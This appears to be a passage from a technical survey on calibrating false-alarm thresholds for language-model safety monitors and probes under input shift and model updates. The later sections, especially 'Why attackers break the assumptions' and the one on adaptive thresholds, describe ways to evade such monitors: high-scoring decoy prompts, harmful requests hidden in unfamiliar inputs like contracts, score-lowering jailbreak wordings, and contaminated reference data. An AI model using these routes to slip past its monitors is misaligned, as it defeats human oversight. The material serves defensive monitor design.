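The operator can avoid much of this risk by computing the statistics only on benign inputs, at the start and at every update. In the example, the original mean and standard deviation would then be 0 and 1. If harmful inputs mistakenly made up 1% of a later sample, the FPR would fall from 1% to about 0.8%, a much smaller error than the jump to 16%. The sample should come from traffic that people have checked, and the statistics should stay fixed between updates so that no user can influence another's score. New standard deviations can change the shape of the score distribution as well as its position, so the operator also needs to reset the threshold on separate benign examples after each update.

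## Recalibrating under shift and what each method guarantees

Collecting new benign examples after every change in traffic is slow, and the next change may make them outdated. Statisticians have developed methods that adjust a threshold to new conditions or guarantee its error rate under stated assumptions. The table compares five of these methods as they apply to a monitor.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Guarantee |
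|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal threshold | New benign inputs resemble the calibration data | Benign examples | Average FPR within budget |
| Weighted conformal threshold | Only the mix of benign inputs changes, and no kind is new | Benign examples and the change in mix | Average FPR within budget on the new mix |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None about the inputs | A verdict on every past decision | Error rate approaches the budget in the long run |
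| Conformal risk control | As for split conformal, and the loss changes in one direction with the threshold | Labelled examples | Average loss within budget |
| Label-shift correction | Only the share of harmful inputs changes | Labelled examples and unlabelled traffic | Estimated share approaches the true one |

### Split conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, turns any score into a decision with a bounded error rate. The split version uses calibration examples that played no part in fitting the score. With n benign scores and a false-alarm budget α, the threshold is

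τ = the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up

For 1,000 scores and a 1% limit on false positives, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Most monitors already use this quantile rule. Conformal prediction adds a proof that the next benign input's score will exceed τ with probability at most α.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the next benign input are exchangeable, which means shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so it has a 10/1,001 chance, just under 1%, of being in the top ten.

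Because this probability is an average over possible calibration samples, a 1% budget needs only 99 examples, compared with 299 for the stricter order-statistic rule described earlier. Gao adds that the stricter rule requires independent examples, not just exchangeable ones.

Neither rule's guarantee holds when prompts come from a different source than the calibration data. Curated Dolly prompts and real users' prompts are not exchangeable, so no proof applied to the 5% thresholds calibrated on Dolly that flagged as many as 30% of ToxicChat prompts.

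### Weighting the calibration data to match a new mix

Suppose an operator calibrates on 1,000 benign inputs, of which 900 are chat prompts and 100 are steps from agent runs. At the chosen threshold, 0.5% of chat prompts and 5% of agent steps raise an alarm, so the FPR is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

The product then changes, and benign traffic becomes 40% chat prompts and 60% agent steps. Each kind of input scores as it did before, but the FPR rises to

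0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.2%

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for such a change by weighting the calibration examples. Each example's weight is the share of such inputs in use divided by their share in calibration, which gives 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 for a chat prompt and 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 for an agent step. About 4.5 chat prompts and 5 agent steps lie above the old threshold, so their weighted share is (4.5 × 0.44 + 5 × 6) / 1,000 = 3.2%, which is the correct new rate.

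To bring the rate back within budget, the monitor computes for each new input x

p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples)

and raises an alarm if p(x) ≤ α. With equal weights, this is the split conformal rule. If the weights are correct, the chance of a false alarm on the new mix is at most α. At a 1% budget, a new agent step in the example raises an alarm only if it outscores all 100 agent steps in the calibration data and at least 891 of the 900 chat prompts.

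The correction makes the sample less informative, because a few examples now carry most of the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a standard heuristic, the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 265

The 1,000 weighted examples have an effective sample size of about 265, which is too small to certify a 1% budget at 95% confidence. The estimate of 3.2% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 100 agent steps. Collecting 500 more agent steps would raise the effective sample size to about 1,290.

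Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They aimed for prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

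An operator who expects the mix to keep changing can avoid weights. If the FPR is at most 1% on chat prompts and at most 1% on agent steps, it is at most 1% on any mixture of the two. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes *multi-distribution* conformal methods, which extend this kind of guarantee to every mixture of the calibrated sources. In the example, a single threshold strict enough for agent steps would be stricter than chat prompts require, so the monitor would miss more attacks in chats.

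### Inputs that the calibration data lack

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of input missing from the calibration data. Suppose long contracts become 10% of benign traffic and the calibration data contain none. Their weight would be 0.1 / 0, which is undefined, and the operator has no contract scores to reweight. If the FPR on everything else is 1%, the overall FPR is 0.9% plus a tenth of the unknown rate on contracts. If 30% of contracts raise an alarm, the overall FPR is 3.9%, and if all of them do, it is 10.9%.

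Taken literally, the formula gives p(x) = 1 if w(x) is infinite for a contract, so the monitor never raises an alarm on any contract. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but an attacker can evade the monitor by putting a harmful request in a contract. It seems safer to send unfamiliar inputs to a second check until the operator has calibrated the monitor on them.

*KMM-CP* (2026), a newer variant of weighted conformal prediction, also assumes that the calibration data cover every kind of input in use. Robotics researchers often rely on approximate exchangeability. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots for failures, sets its thresholds using successful runs on familiar tasks and acknowledges that this assumption holds only approximately on new ones.

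The FPR can be bounded without weights, but the bound is loose. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note in *ConformalGuard* that the FPR can exceed its budget by at most the total variation distance between the old and new benign inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example it is 0.5, because agent steps rose from 10% to 60% of benign traffic. Adding the 1% budget gives a bound of 51%, while the true rate is 3.2%.

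### Estimating the weights from traffic

The operator in the example knew which inputs were agent steps. When inputs have no such label, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If q is its probability that an input is new, the estimated weight is proportional to q / (1 − q). This needs only unlabelled inputs, but the classifier's probabilities have to be accurate.

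With language-model data, the classifier used to estimate the weights can separate old from new inputs too well. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated weights from the internal vectors of four safety classifiers. For three of them, the weight-estimating classifier separated old from new inputs perfectly. Every calibration example then received the smallest weight the method allowed, so all the weights were equal and the correction did nothing, without producing an error message.

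On a shift between time periods, compressing the vectors to 32 numbers raised the share of inputs whose correct label was in the prediction set by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat that measurement on the other shifts. For a monitor, weights based on a few known properties, such as the product, language or length of an input, are probably more reliable than weights based on thousands of activation values. The effective sample size is not a sufficient check on the weights, because it is highest when all the weights are equal.

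Leong also tested an alarm that detects shift by comparing the distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores with a stored one. It detected 86.8% of the constructed shifts, but most of these were large changes that replaced benign prompts with harmful ones. A shift detector's own threshold can also fail to transfer. On mixed traffic like that of a real product, the alarm's false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

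### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the inputs change. Their method instead needs to know, after each decision, whether it was an error. For false alarms, the monitor keeps a working budget aₜ, sets its threshold at the matching quantile, and after each benign input updates

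aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the input raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. A false alarm reduces the working budget and so raises the threshold, while each benign input that passes lowers the threshold slightly. After T benign inputs, the share that raised an alarm differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a 1% budget and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, this bound is 199 / T, so it guarantees an FPR within one percentage point of the budget only after about 20,000 benign inputs. The method can adapt faster in practice. When Gibbs and Candès used it to predict ranges for the volatility of share prices, the adaptive ranges for Fannie Mae stayed close to their 90% coverage target through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed ranges did not.

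Reviewers can get much of the feedback a monitor needs on false alarms by reading every alarm. They can count every input that raises no alarm as benign with little error while attacks are rare. Feedback on detection is much harder to get, because nobody reviews a missed attack unless it is discovered some other way.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, and an attacker can exploit this. With these settings, three false alarms in a row reduce the working budget from 1% to below zero. The monitor then raises no alarms until about 97 benign inputs have passed. An attacker could submit three harmless prompts written to score very high, wait for the verdicts, and then send a harmful one. A smaller step size makes this harder but slows adaptation. At 0.0001, it would take nearly a million benign inputs before the bound guaranteed an average false-alarm rate within one percentage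 point of the target.

Choosing the step size is difficult even without an attacker. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), points out that much of the theory behind the choice compares scores with a fixed reference distribution, which is a problem when the data shift.

### Controlling a loss other than false alarms

A false alarm can cost more or less depending on what it interrupts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum B and never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. For false alarms, the cautious direction is a higher threshold, and the rule chooses the lowest τ for which

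(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next exchangeable example is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the method gives the split conformal threshold. An operator could instead define the loss as the share of a benign agent's tool calls that the monitor blocks. In a medical imaging test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α to 10% for the share of tumour pixels that a model missed, and the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

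The rule does not cover a loss that combines false alarms with missed attacks, because raising the threshold reduces one and increases the other. The weighted error used to choose thresholds in the Gemini probe study is such a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for these losses the true average can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the budget. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof of the rule's guarantee ultimately depends on stability, meaning that the chosen setting changes little when the data change slightly. This allows guarantees for some losses the rule does not cover, if the operator can establish stability.

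In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied risk control to answers that a language model is still writing. A separate verifier model scores each step for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. A safe answer counts as at most one false alarm, however many of its steps score too low, so the false-alarm budget applies to whole answers. They tested both the average guarantee and a stricter one that holds for all but a chosen fraction of calibration samples.

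On mathematics problems, both versions kept false alarms within budget and flagged wrong answers about halfway through. A more complex sequential test raised alarms much later, and one variant exceeded its 5% and 10% false-alarm budgets on answers from Mistral-7B. Detection depended mainly on the verifier. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs with a verifier fine-tuned for the dataset, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard on red-team conversations. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the writing model's token probabilities, detection near a 30% false-alarm budget fell from over 90% to about 50%.

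These results show that the guarantee holds when calibration and test data come from the same distribution, but they do not cover a change of distribution. The verifiers also take text as input, although the same formulas apply to a probe's scores.

### When only the share of attacks changes

Under label shift, a threshold set on benign examples keeps its FPR because, as Shire and Kim note, FPR depends only on benign scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version of weighted conformal prediction for label shift. This version gives every example of a class the same weight, so an entirely benign calibration set yields the same threshold as it would without weighting.

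A threshold set to flag a fixed share of unlabelled traffic rises as attacks become more common, because attacks make up some of the flagged inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example, a threshold set on benign traffic with a 1% FPR catches 75% of attacks. If the operator instead flags the top 1% of all traffic, and 2% of traffic is harmful, the threshold rises to 3.11 and the TPR falls to 45%. When 5% is harmful, the TPR falls to 20% and the FPR to 0.006%.

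Label-shift correction estimates the new harmful share. In Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the estimate comes from the classifier's known error rates and its outputs on new traffic. For a monitor that flags a share A of live inputs, it is

π = (A − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

As the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, the estimate approaches the true share, provided that scores within each class have not changed and the TPR differs from the FPR. An operator can then correct a probability g from a classifier trained with a harmful share π₀:

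corrected probability = g · π/π₀ / (g · π/π₀ + (1 − g) · (1 − π)/(1 − π₀))

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) also uses this formula to estimate the share. The method starts from the old share, corrects every probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new share, and repeats until the share stops changing. In one test, the classifier was trained on equal proportions of each class, but one class made up 10% of the new data. The method estimated that class's share at 14.7%, while the error-rate method estimated 18.1%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%.

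Attacks are usually much rarer than 10%, which makes the estimate unreliable even when the error in the FPR is small. An FPR near 1%, measured on 1,000 benign prompts, has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With a TPR of 75%, an error of that size shifts the estimated harmful share by about 0.4 points, which is four times the true share if one input in a thousand is harmful.

The estimate is also wrong if the benign inputs have changed. In the example with chat prompts and agent steps, alarms rose from 0.95% to 3.2% of benign traffic. With a TPR of 75%, the formula would put the harmful share at 3% even if there were no attacks. Lipton and colleagues stress that correcting for shift without labels is impossible unless one assumes something about what stayed the same. Reviewing a random sample of the new alarms would show whether attacks or false alarms had increased.

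### Guarantees for language-model monitors

Careful counting can matter more than the choice of method for controlling false alarms. Bista and colleagues compared a conformal threshold with three others on emails scored by a fine-tuned BERT classifier, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The conformal threshold used 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% limit on the false positive rate (FPR). On Claude's scores, it gave an FPR of 0.8%, while the other three methods gave 4.0%. Those methods used 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for sampling error to explain a miss that large. Tied scores are the likely cause, because Claude returned only 11 different values and the threshold had to fall between two of them.

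As a tradeoff, the conformal threshold lowered detection of phishing and spam emails from 93.8% to 87.5% with Claude's scores and from 88.7% to 56.4% with GPT-4o's. Averaging three varied GPT-4o scores per email produced more distinct values and raised detection to 73.2%, with an FPR of 0.5%.

Some recent methods also guarantee a minimum detection rate, which requires labelled failures or attacks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a probe on internal states to monitor models that control robots. One of its rules accepts a threshold only if it passes two exact binomial tests, one for false alarms on successful runs and one for failures caught in time. If no threshold passes both, the method abstains. Certifying 90% detection at a single threshold with 95% confidence requires at least 29 failures, even if the monitor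 catches all of them.

Schirmer and colleagues' method can also set a threshold that limits missed detections. Under strict limits, its false-alarm rate on mathematics problems was high, as one would expect with an imperfect verifier.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates its threshold on conversations in which someone tries to jailbreak the model over several turns. It uses the least strict threshold that stops enough of these conversations before the user sees an unsafe answer. If a new conversation is exchangeable with them, the monitor stops it in time with at least the target probability, such as 95%. Nineteen attack conversations are enough to compute a threshold for that target. Stopping every conversation would also meet the target, so the number of harmless users interrupted still depends on the monitor's score.

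Zhang and colleagues explain that exchangeability applies to whole conversations, so attackers can adapt from one turn to the next without violating it. The assumption holds, for example, if a developer hires red teams at random from a fixed pool and future attackers come from the same pool. That is reasonable for a planned test, but much less so for attacks from the public.

### Why attackers break the assumptions

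A guarantee on false alarms for benign inputs does not limit how many attacks a monitor misses. A monitor that gave every input a random score would satisfy a 1% false-alarm guarantee but catch only 1% of attacks. If an attacker finds a wording that lowers the score of a harmful request, the detection rate for that attack can fall to zero while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover detection.

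Calibrating on attacks doesn't solve this, because attackers choose their inputs after the operator has fixed the threshold. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of attacks like those in its calibration data. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one past the monitor, and can then reuse or share it. Later attacks are then copies of one the monitor misses, rather than random draws from the calibrated population. Benign users have no reason to search for such cases, so exchangeability is more plausible for them.

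Leong's experiments suggest how much this selection matters. A gradient-based attack modified harmful prompts until a DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that fooled DeBERTa. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, an attacker with full access to both pushed both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

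Risk control can account for an attacker's choice of how to alter an input if the operator can list the options in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each example's loss with its worst value over a fixed set of changes. For a monitor, the operator could put each harmful calibration request into every known jailbreak template, keep the lowest score, and set the threshold so that the monitor misses at most 5% of these worst cases. The guarantee then holds even if attackers know the threshold and pick the best template for each request, but only if the template is on the list and their requests resemble the calibration ones.

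## Checking and repairing a monitor after the model is updated

Most of the tests described so far changed the inputs and kept the model the same. But developers often change the model too, by releasing new versions, fine-tuning it for particular uses or compressing it to save computing power. An operator can check the effect of an update by running the same prompts through the old and new versions. If the prompt format also stays the same, any change in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the activations.

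Shire and Kim measured what an update does to a fixed threshold. They trained a linear probe on the old version of a model and set its threshold for a 1% FPR. They then applied the probe's weights, stored means and standard deviations, and threshold unchanged to the new version. They did this for 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

### Frozen thresholds on 16 public updates

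In nine of the comparisons, both versions of the model were given the prompts as raw text. Nearly all of these compared a base model with its chat version. The other nine covered later updates, mostly from one chat model to the next, and gave each model the prompts in its own chat format.

Each probe uses the average activation over a prompt's tokens at one layer. Shire and Kim set the thresholds using 1,000 benign prompts for the raw-text comparisons and 5,000 for the chat-format ones. To reduce sampling error, they redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results. As a control, they ran one unchanged model on two types of GPU, and the FPR changed by at most 0.3%.

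The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table shows these eleven.

| Update | Prompts | New FPR ÷ old FPR | TPR, old model | TPR, new model | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | +0.001 |
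| OLMo-2-7B, base to first tuning stage | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | +0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38.0% | 57.0% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | −0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41.1% | 53.5% | +0.004 |
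| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% | 79.8% | +0.005 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | −0.004 |

In the other seven comparisons, the new FPR was between 0.78 and 1.58 times the old one.

The FPR rose most for Mistral-7B on Aegis 2.0, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The table lists this as a 17.4-fold increase, rather than about 15-fold, because it averages the ratio over the 1,000 splits. Detection also rose in all ten comparisons where the FPR doubled, so an operator who tested only on harmful prompts would have thought the monitor had improved.

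The update from Mistral-7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 is more dangerous because its effect on the monitor is easy to miss. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but false alarms nearly stopped, so users would have had less reason to complain. AUROC was still 0.973. If the scores followed Gaussian distributions of equal width, that AUROC would allow a TPR of about 66% at a 1% FPR, so the position of the threshold probably caused most of the lost detection.

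Some of the smaller changes are close to what sampling error can produce. Shire and Kim checked whether the false positive rate (FPR) after each of the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0 missed its target by more than the old model's FPR did from split to split. At a 1% target, only two clearly did. At a 5% target, where more prompts lie above the threshold and the estimate is steadier, six did. But the FPR changed by a smaller factor at 5%, and it doubled or halved in only six of the 18 comparisons.

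The study can't show whether turning a base model into a chat model does the most damage. Eight of the nine raw-text comparisons are in the table and only three of the chat-format ones, but the two sets also differ in prompt format and calibration data. The results also depend on which activations the probe uses. When Shire and Kim used the activation at the last position of the chat template instead of the average, none of the chat-format updates doubled the FPR and three cut it by more than half. An operator therefore can't use someone else's results on the same update to predict even whether the FPR will rise or fall.

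### Why similar models can need different thresholds

Comparing the two models' activations directly doesn't reveal the damage either. Linear centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity, equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. It was at least 0.993 at every layer for the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the FPR more than tripled.

Conversely, a large change in the activations can leave the ranking intact. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from each of four base models to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on new types of prompt changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Movement at right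 angles to a linear probe's weight vector doesn't change its score, so much of the rotation may not have affected the scores.

Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused but that their thresholds need recalibrating on each new dataset. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Shire and Kim saw a similar effect at a 1% threshold. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5.3%.

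A small change to a model can greatly raise a monitor's false positive rate (FPR) if the change is in the wrong direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral base model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After 25 steps on Alpaca's everyday instructions, the FPR at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, it was 21 times its target. Longer training did not make the FPR worse.

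They also measured how the average benign activation had moved at their selected middle layer. With each of the 4,096 dimensions measured in standard deviations, the shift was 29 units long for Alpaca and 51 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Both shifts were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041. Length times cosine gives the movement along that direction, about −0.04 for Alpaca and 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Safety training apparently moved benign prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful, though this is Shire and Kim's interpretation and they trained each fine-tuned model only once.

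### Two numbers that explain most of the change

If an update mainly shifts and stretches the benign scores, their mean and standard deviation should be enough to account for the new FPR. Shire and Kim tested this with a two-moment model. With μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for those after it, the model replaces each old score by

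modelled new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀

It then counts how many of these modelled scores exceed the old threshold. In the worked example at the start, the threshold is 2.33, the mean rises by 0.5 and the spread widens by a fifth. A prompt that used to score 1.6 now has a modelled score of 2.42 and raises an alarm. That example assumed Gaussian scores, but the two-moment model uses the actual old scores and so keeps the shape of their tail.

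Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for 63 cases (nine chat-format updates at each of seven layers) in their own repository before any of the test scores existed. Their model predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a simpler version that used only the shift in the mean.

Many of these cases were easy to estimate because the FPR had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close enough in 17 and the mean-only version in nine. The change in spread is therefore an important part of the change in FPR, as expected for a threshold far out in the tail. The model needs the new scores of the same benign prompts whose FPR it estimates, so it can only explain a change after it has happened.

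In most cases, the update barely affected how well the probes ranked inputs. When Shire and Kim retrained probes on the updated models, AUROC typically rose by less than 0.01. The activations still contained the information the monitor needed, but the probe scores were on a scale that no longer suited the threshold.

### A check without new labels

The same two statistics give a quick check. The operator scores the stored calibration prompts with the new model and computes

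estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((τ − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀) / σ₀)]

The check divides the Gaussian estimate of the false positive rate after the update by the estimate from before the update, both at the old threshold τ. It raises a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, with the spread unchanged, raising the mean by 0.5 gives a ratio of 3.4 and a warning, while raising it by 0.2 gives 1.7 and no warning.

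Shire and Kim tried this on the raw-text comparisons at many layers, 156 cases in all, and tested it on benign prompts that had played no part in the estimate. They call a case damaged if its FPR at least doubled or fell to half or less. They compared the check with three others:

- a rule based on AUROC, which warns if AUROC falls by 0.05 or more or ends below 0.70
- a direct count of how many stored benign prompts exceed the old threshold before and after the update
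- a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between the old and new distributions of benign scores

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged nearly half of the harmless updates because it also detects changes in the middle of the distribution, which need not affect the tail. With 1,000 or more stored prompts, an operator can just count those that exceed the threshold, which is simpler than estimating the ratio and worked about as well. With only 200, about two would exceed a 1% threshold, and the estimated ratio identified the damaged cases better because it uses every score.

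The 156 cases provide less evidence for these percentages than 156 independent cases would, because they come from only nine comparisons and neighbouring layers behave alike. The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, few layers were damaged, and the estimated ratio missed about two thirds of them.

### Repairs compared by the false-positive rate they produce

Shire and Kim tested several repairs that need no new labels, each on the nine raw-text comparisons. The table gives the FPR after each repair, averaged over the splits, for a target of 1%.

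| Repair | FPR after repair |
|---|---|
| Threshold re-set on stored benign prompts | 0.98% to 1.02% |
| Threshold re-set on new benign prompts of the same kind | 0.96% to 1.02% |
| Threshold matched to the old alarm rate on live traffic, harmful share unchanged | 0.98% to 1.09% |
| The same, after the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12% to 0.31% |
| Re-standardization on the probe's original training prompts | 1.0% to 1.7% |
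| Re-standardization on live traffic, 1% of it harmful | 4.7% to 24.4% |

Re-setting the threshold was the most accurate option and also requires the least work. The operator runs the stored prompts through the new model once and takes the same quantile as before. With 1,000 prompts, any single re-set still has a sampling error of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%, which is not visible in the averages. Re-setting also worked for a small nonlinear probe, whose frozen threshold had failed in seven of the nine comparisons.

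Re-setting the threshold restores the false positive rate (FPR), but detection depends on how well the old probe ranks prompts in the new model. For Mistral-7B on Aegis 2.0, the true positive rate (TPR) was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the re-set. The frozen threshold had given a TPR of 79.1%, mostly because it flagged so many prompts. In the other models, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

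The benign prompts also need to resemble those used to validate the original threshold. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous study in which re-setting the threshold brought the FPR back to its target only under this condition.

Setting the threshold to match the old alarm rate on live traffic requires no benign prompts, but detection fell to between 20.5% and 32.0% when the harmful share of traffic rose to 5%.

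Re-standardization, which keeps the old threshold, worked fairly well when it used the original training prompts, half of which were harmful. When it used live traffic, it did worse than no repair in eight of the nine comparisons because, as described earlier, the mix of harmful and benign prompts differed from the mix behind the original statistics. Using only benign prompts failed for the same reason.

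All these repairs depend on the data used to make them, and even slight contamination can badly weaken them. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up about 1% of the reference data, the re-set threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. It would also raise almost no false alarms, so operators would see no sign of a problem. Operators should limit who can change the reference prompts, check before each re-set that nobody has altered them, and have a person read the highest-scoring ones.

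### Why Duan recommended a different repair

A few months earlier, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, had recommended realigning the activations as the default repair. Realignment runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores the mapped activation:

s = w · (A h) + b

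Duan froze probes for four tasks on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them at six layers after twelve kinds of update, for 2,520 results. A probe counted as stale if it failed the AUROC rule above, which Shire and Kim took from Duan's criteria. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, compared with 43% after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, at 57%, and probes that separate unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe were the least fragile, at 8%.

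In a further test of 216 cases, 111 were stale, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the typical recovery was much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their own 18 comparisons, and none counted as stale. The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things, a difference Varshney (2026) illustrates with constructed scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Shifting every score by the same amount left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, AUROC fell, and a new threshold recovered only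 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

Shire and Kim's updates mostly resembled a shift in scores, while many of Duan's damaged the ranking. Resetting the threshold can't repair a damaged ranking, and realignment doesn't necessarily repair the FPR. Duan does not name a method for fitting the map, so Shire and Kim tried two on their 18 comparisons and nine fine-tunes. Both maps preserved AUROC, but the FPR was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Fitting a map to typical activations evidently doesn't ensure that the right number of benign prompts score above the threshold, so an operator has to set the threshold again after realigning.

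Duan found that the share of harmful prompts caught by harmfulness probes at a 1% FPR fell by a median of 10 percentage points, while AUROC fell by only 0.024. But this measure resets the threshold to give a 1% FPR on the new scores, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the old threshold would raise. Duan's reassuring result for quantization also covers only how the scores rank inputs. Varshney notes that some quantization methods add constant offsets to the activations, which could change a threshold's FPR without affecting AUROC.

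The reason the ranking suffered more in Duan's study is less clear. Shire and Kim's fine-tunes lowered AUROC by a median of about 0.009, against 0.037 for Duan's LoRA updates, and they say they can't explain the gap from their data. Duan trained probes on at most 700 prompts, read only the last token and included every layer tested, whereas Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts, averaged over tokens and reported the best layer. Reading a single token position may be less stable. When Shire and Kim read only one, AUROC fell by as much as 0.048, just short of Duan's limit.

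*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a third approach, which describes each activation by its angles to a shared set of examples. This preserved AUROC better than standard probes did after updates, but it too would need a new threshold.

### A routine for each update

All these repairs were tested on model updates. Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim tested whether the repairs keep a threshold accurate on jailbreaks or agent runs. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because correcting for a new model does not fix errors caused by a change in inputs. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and on the same model it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

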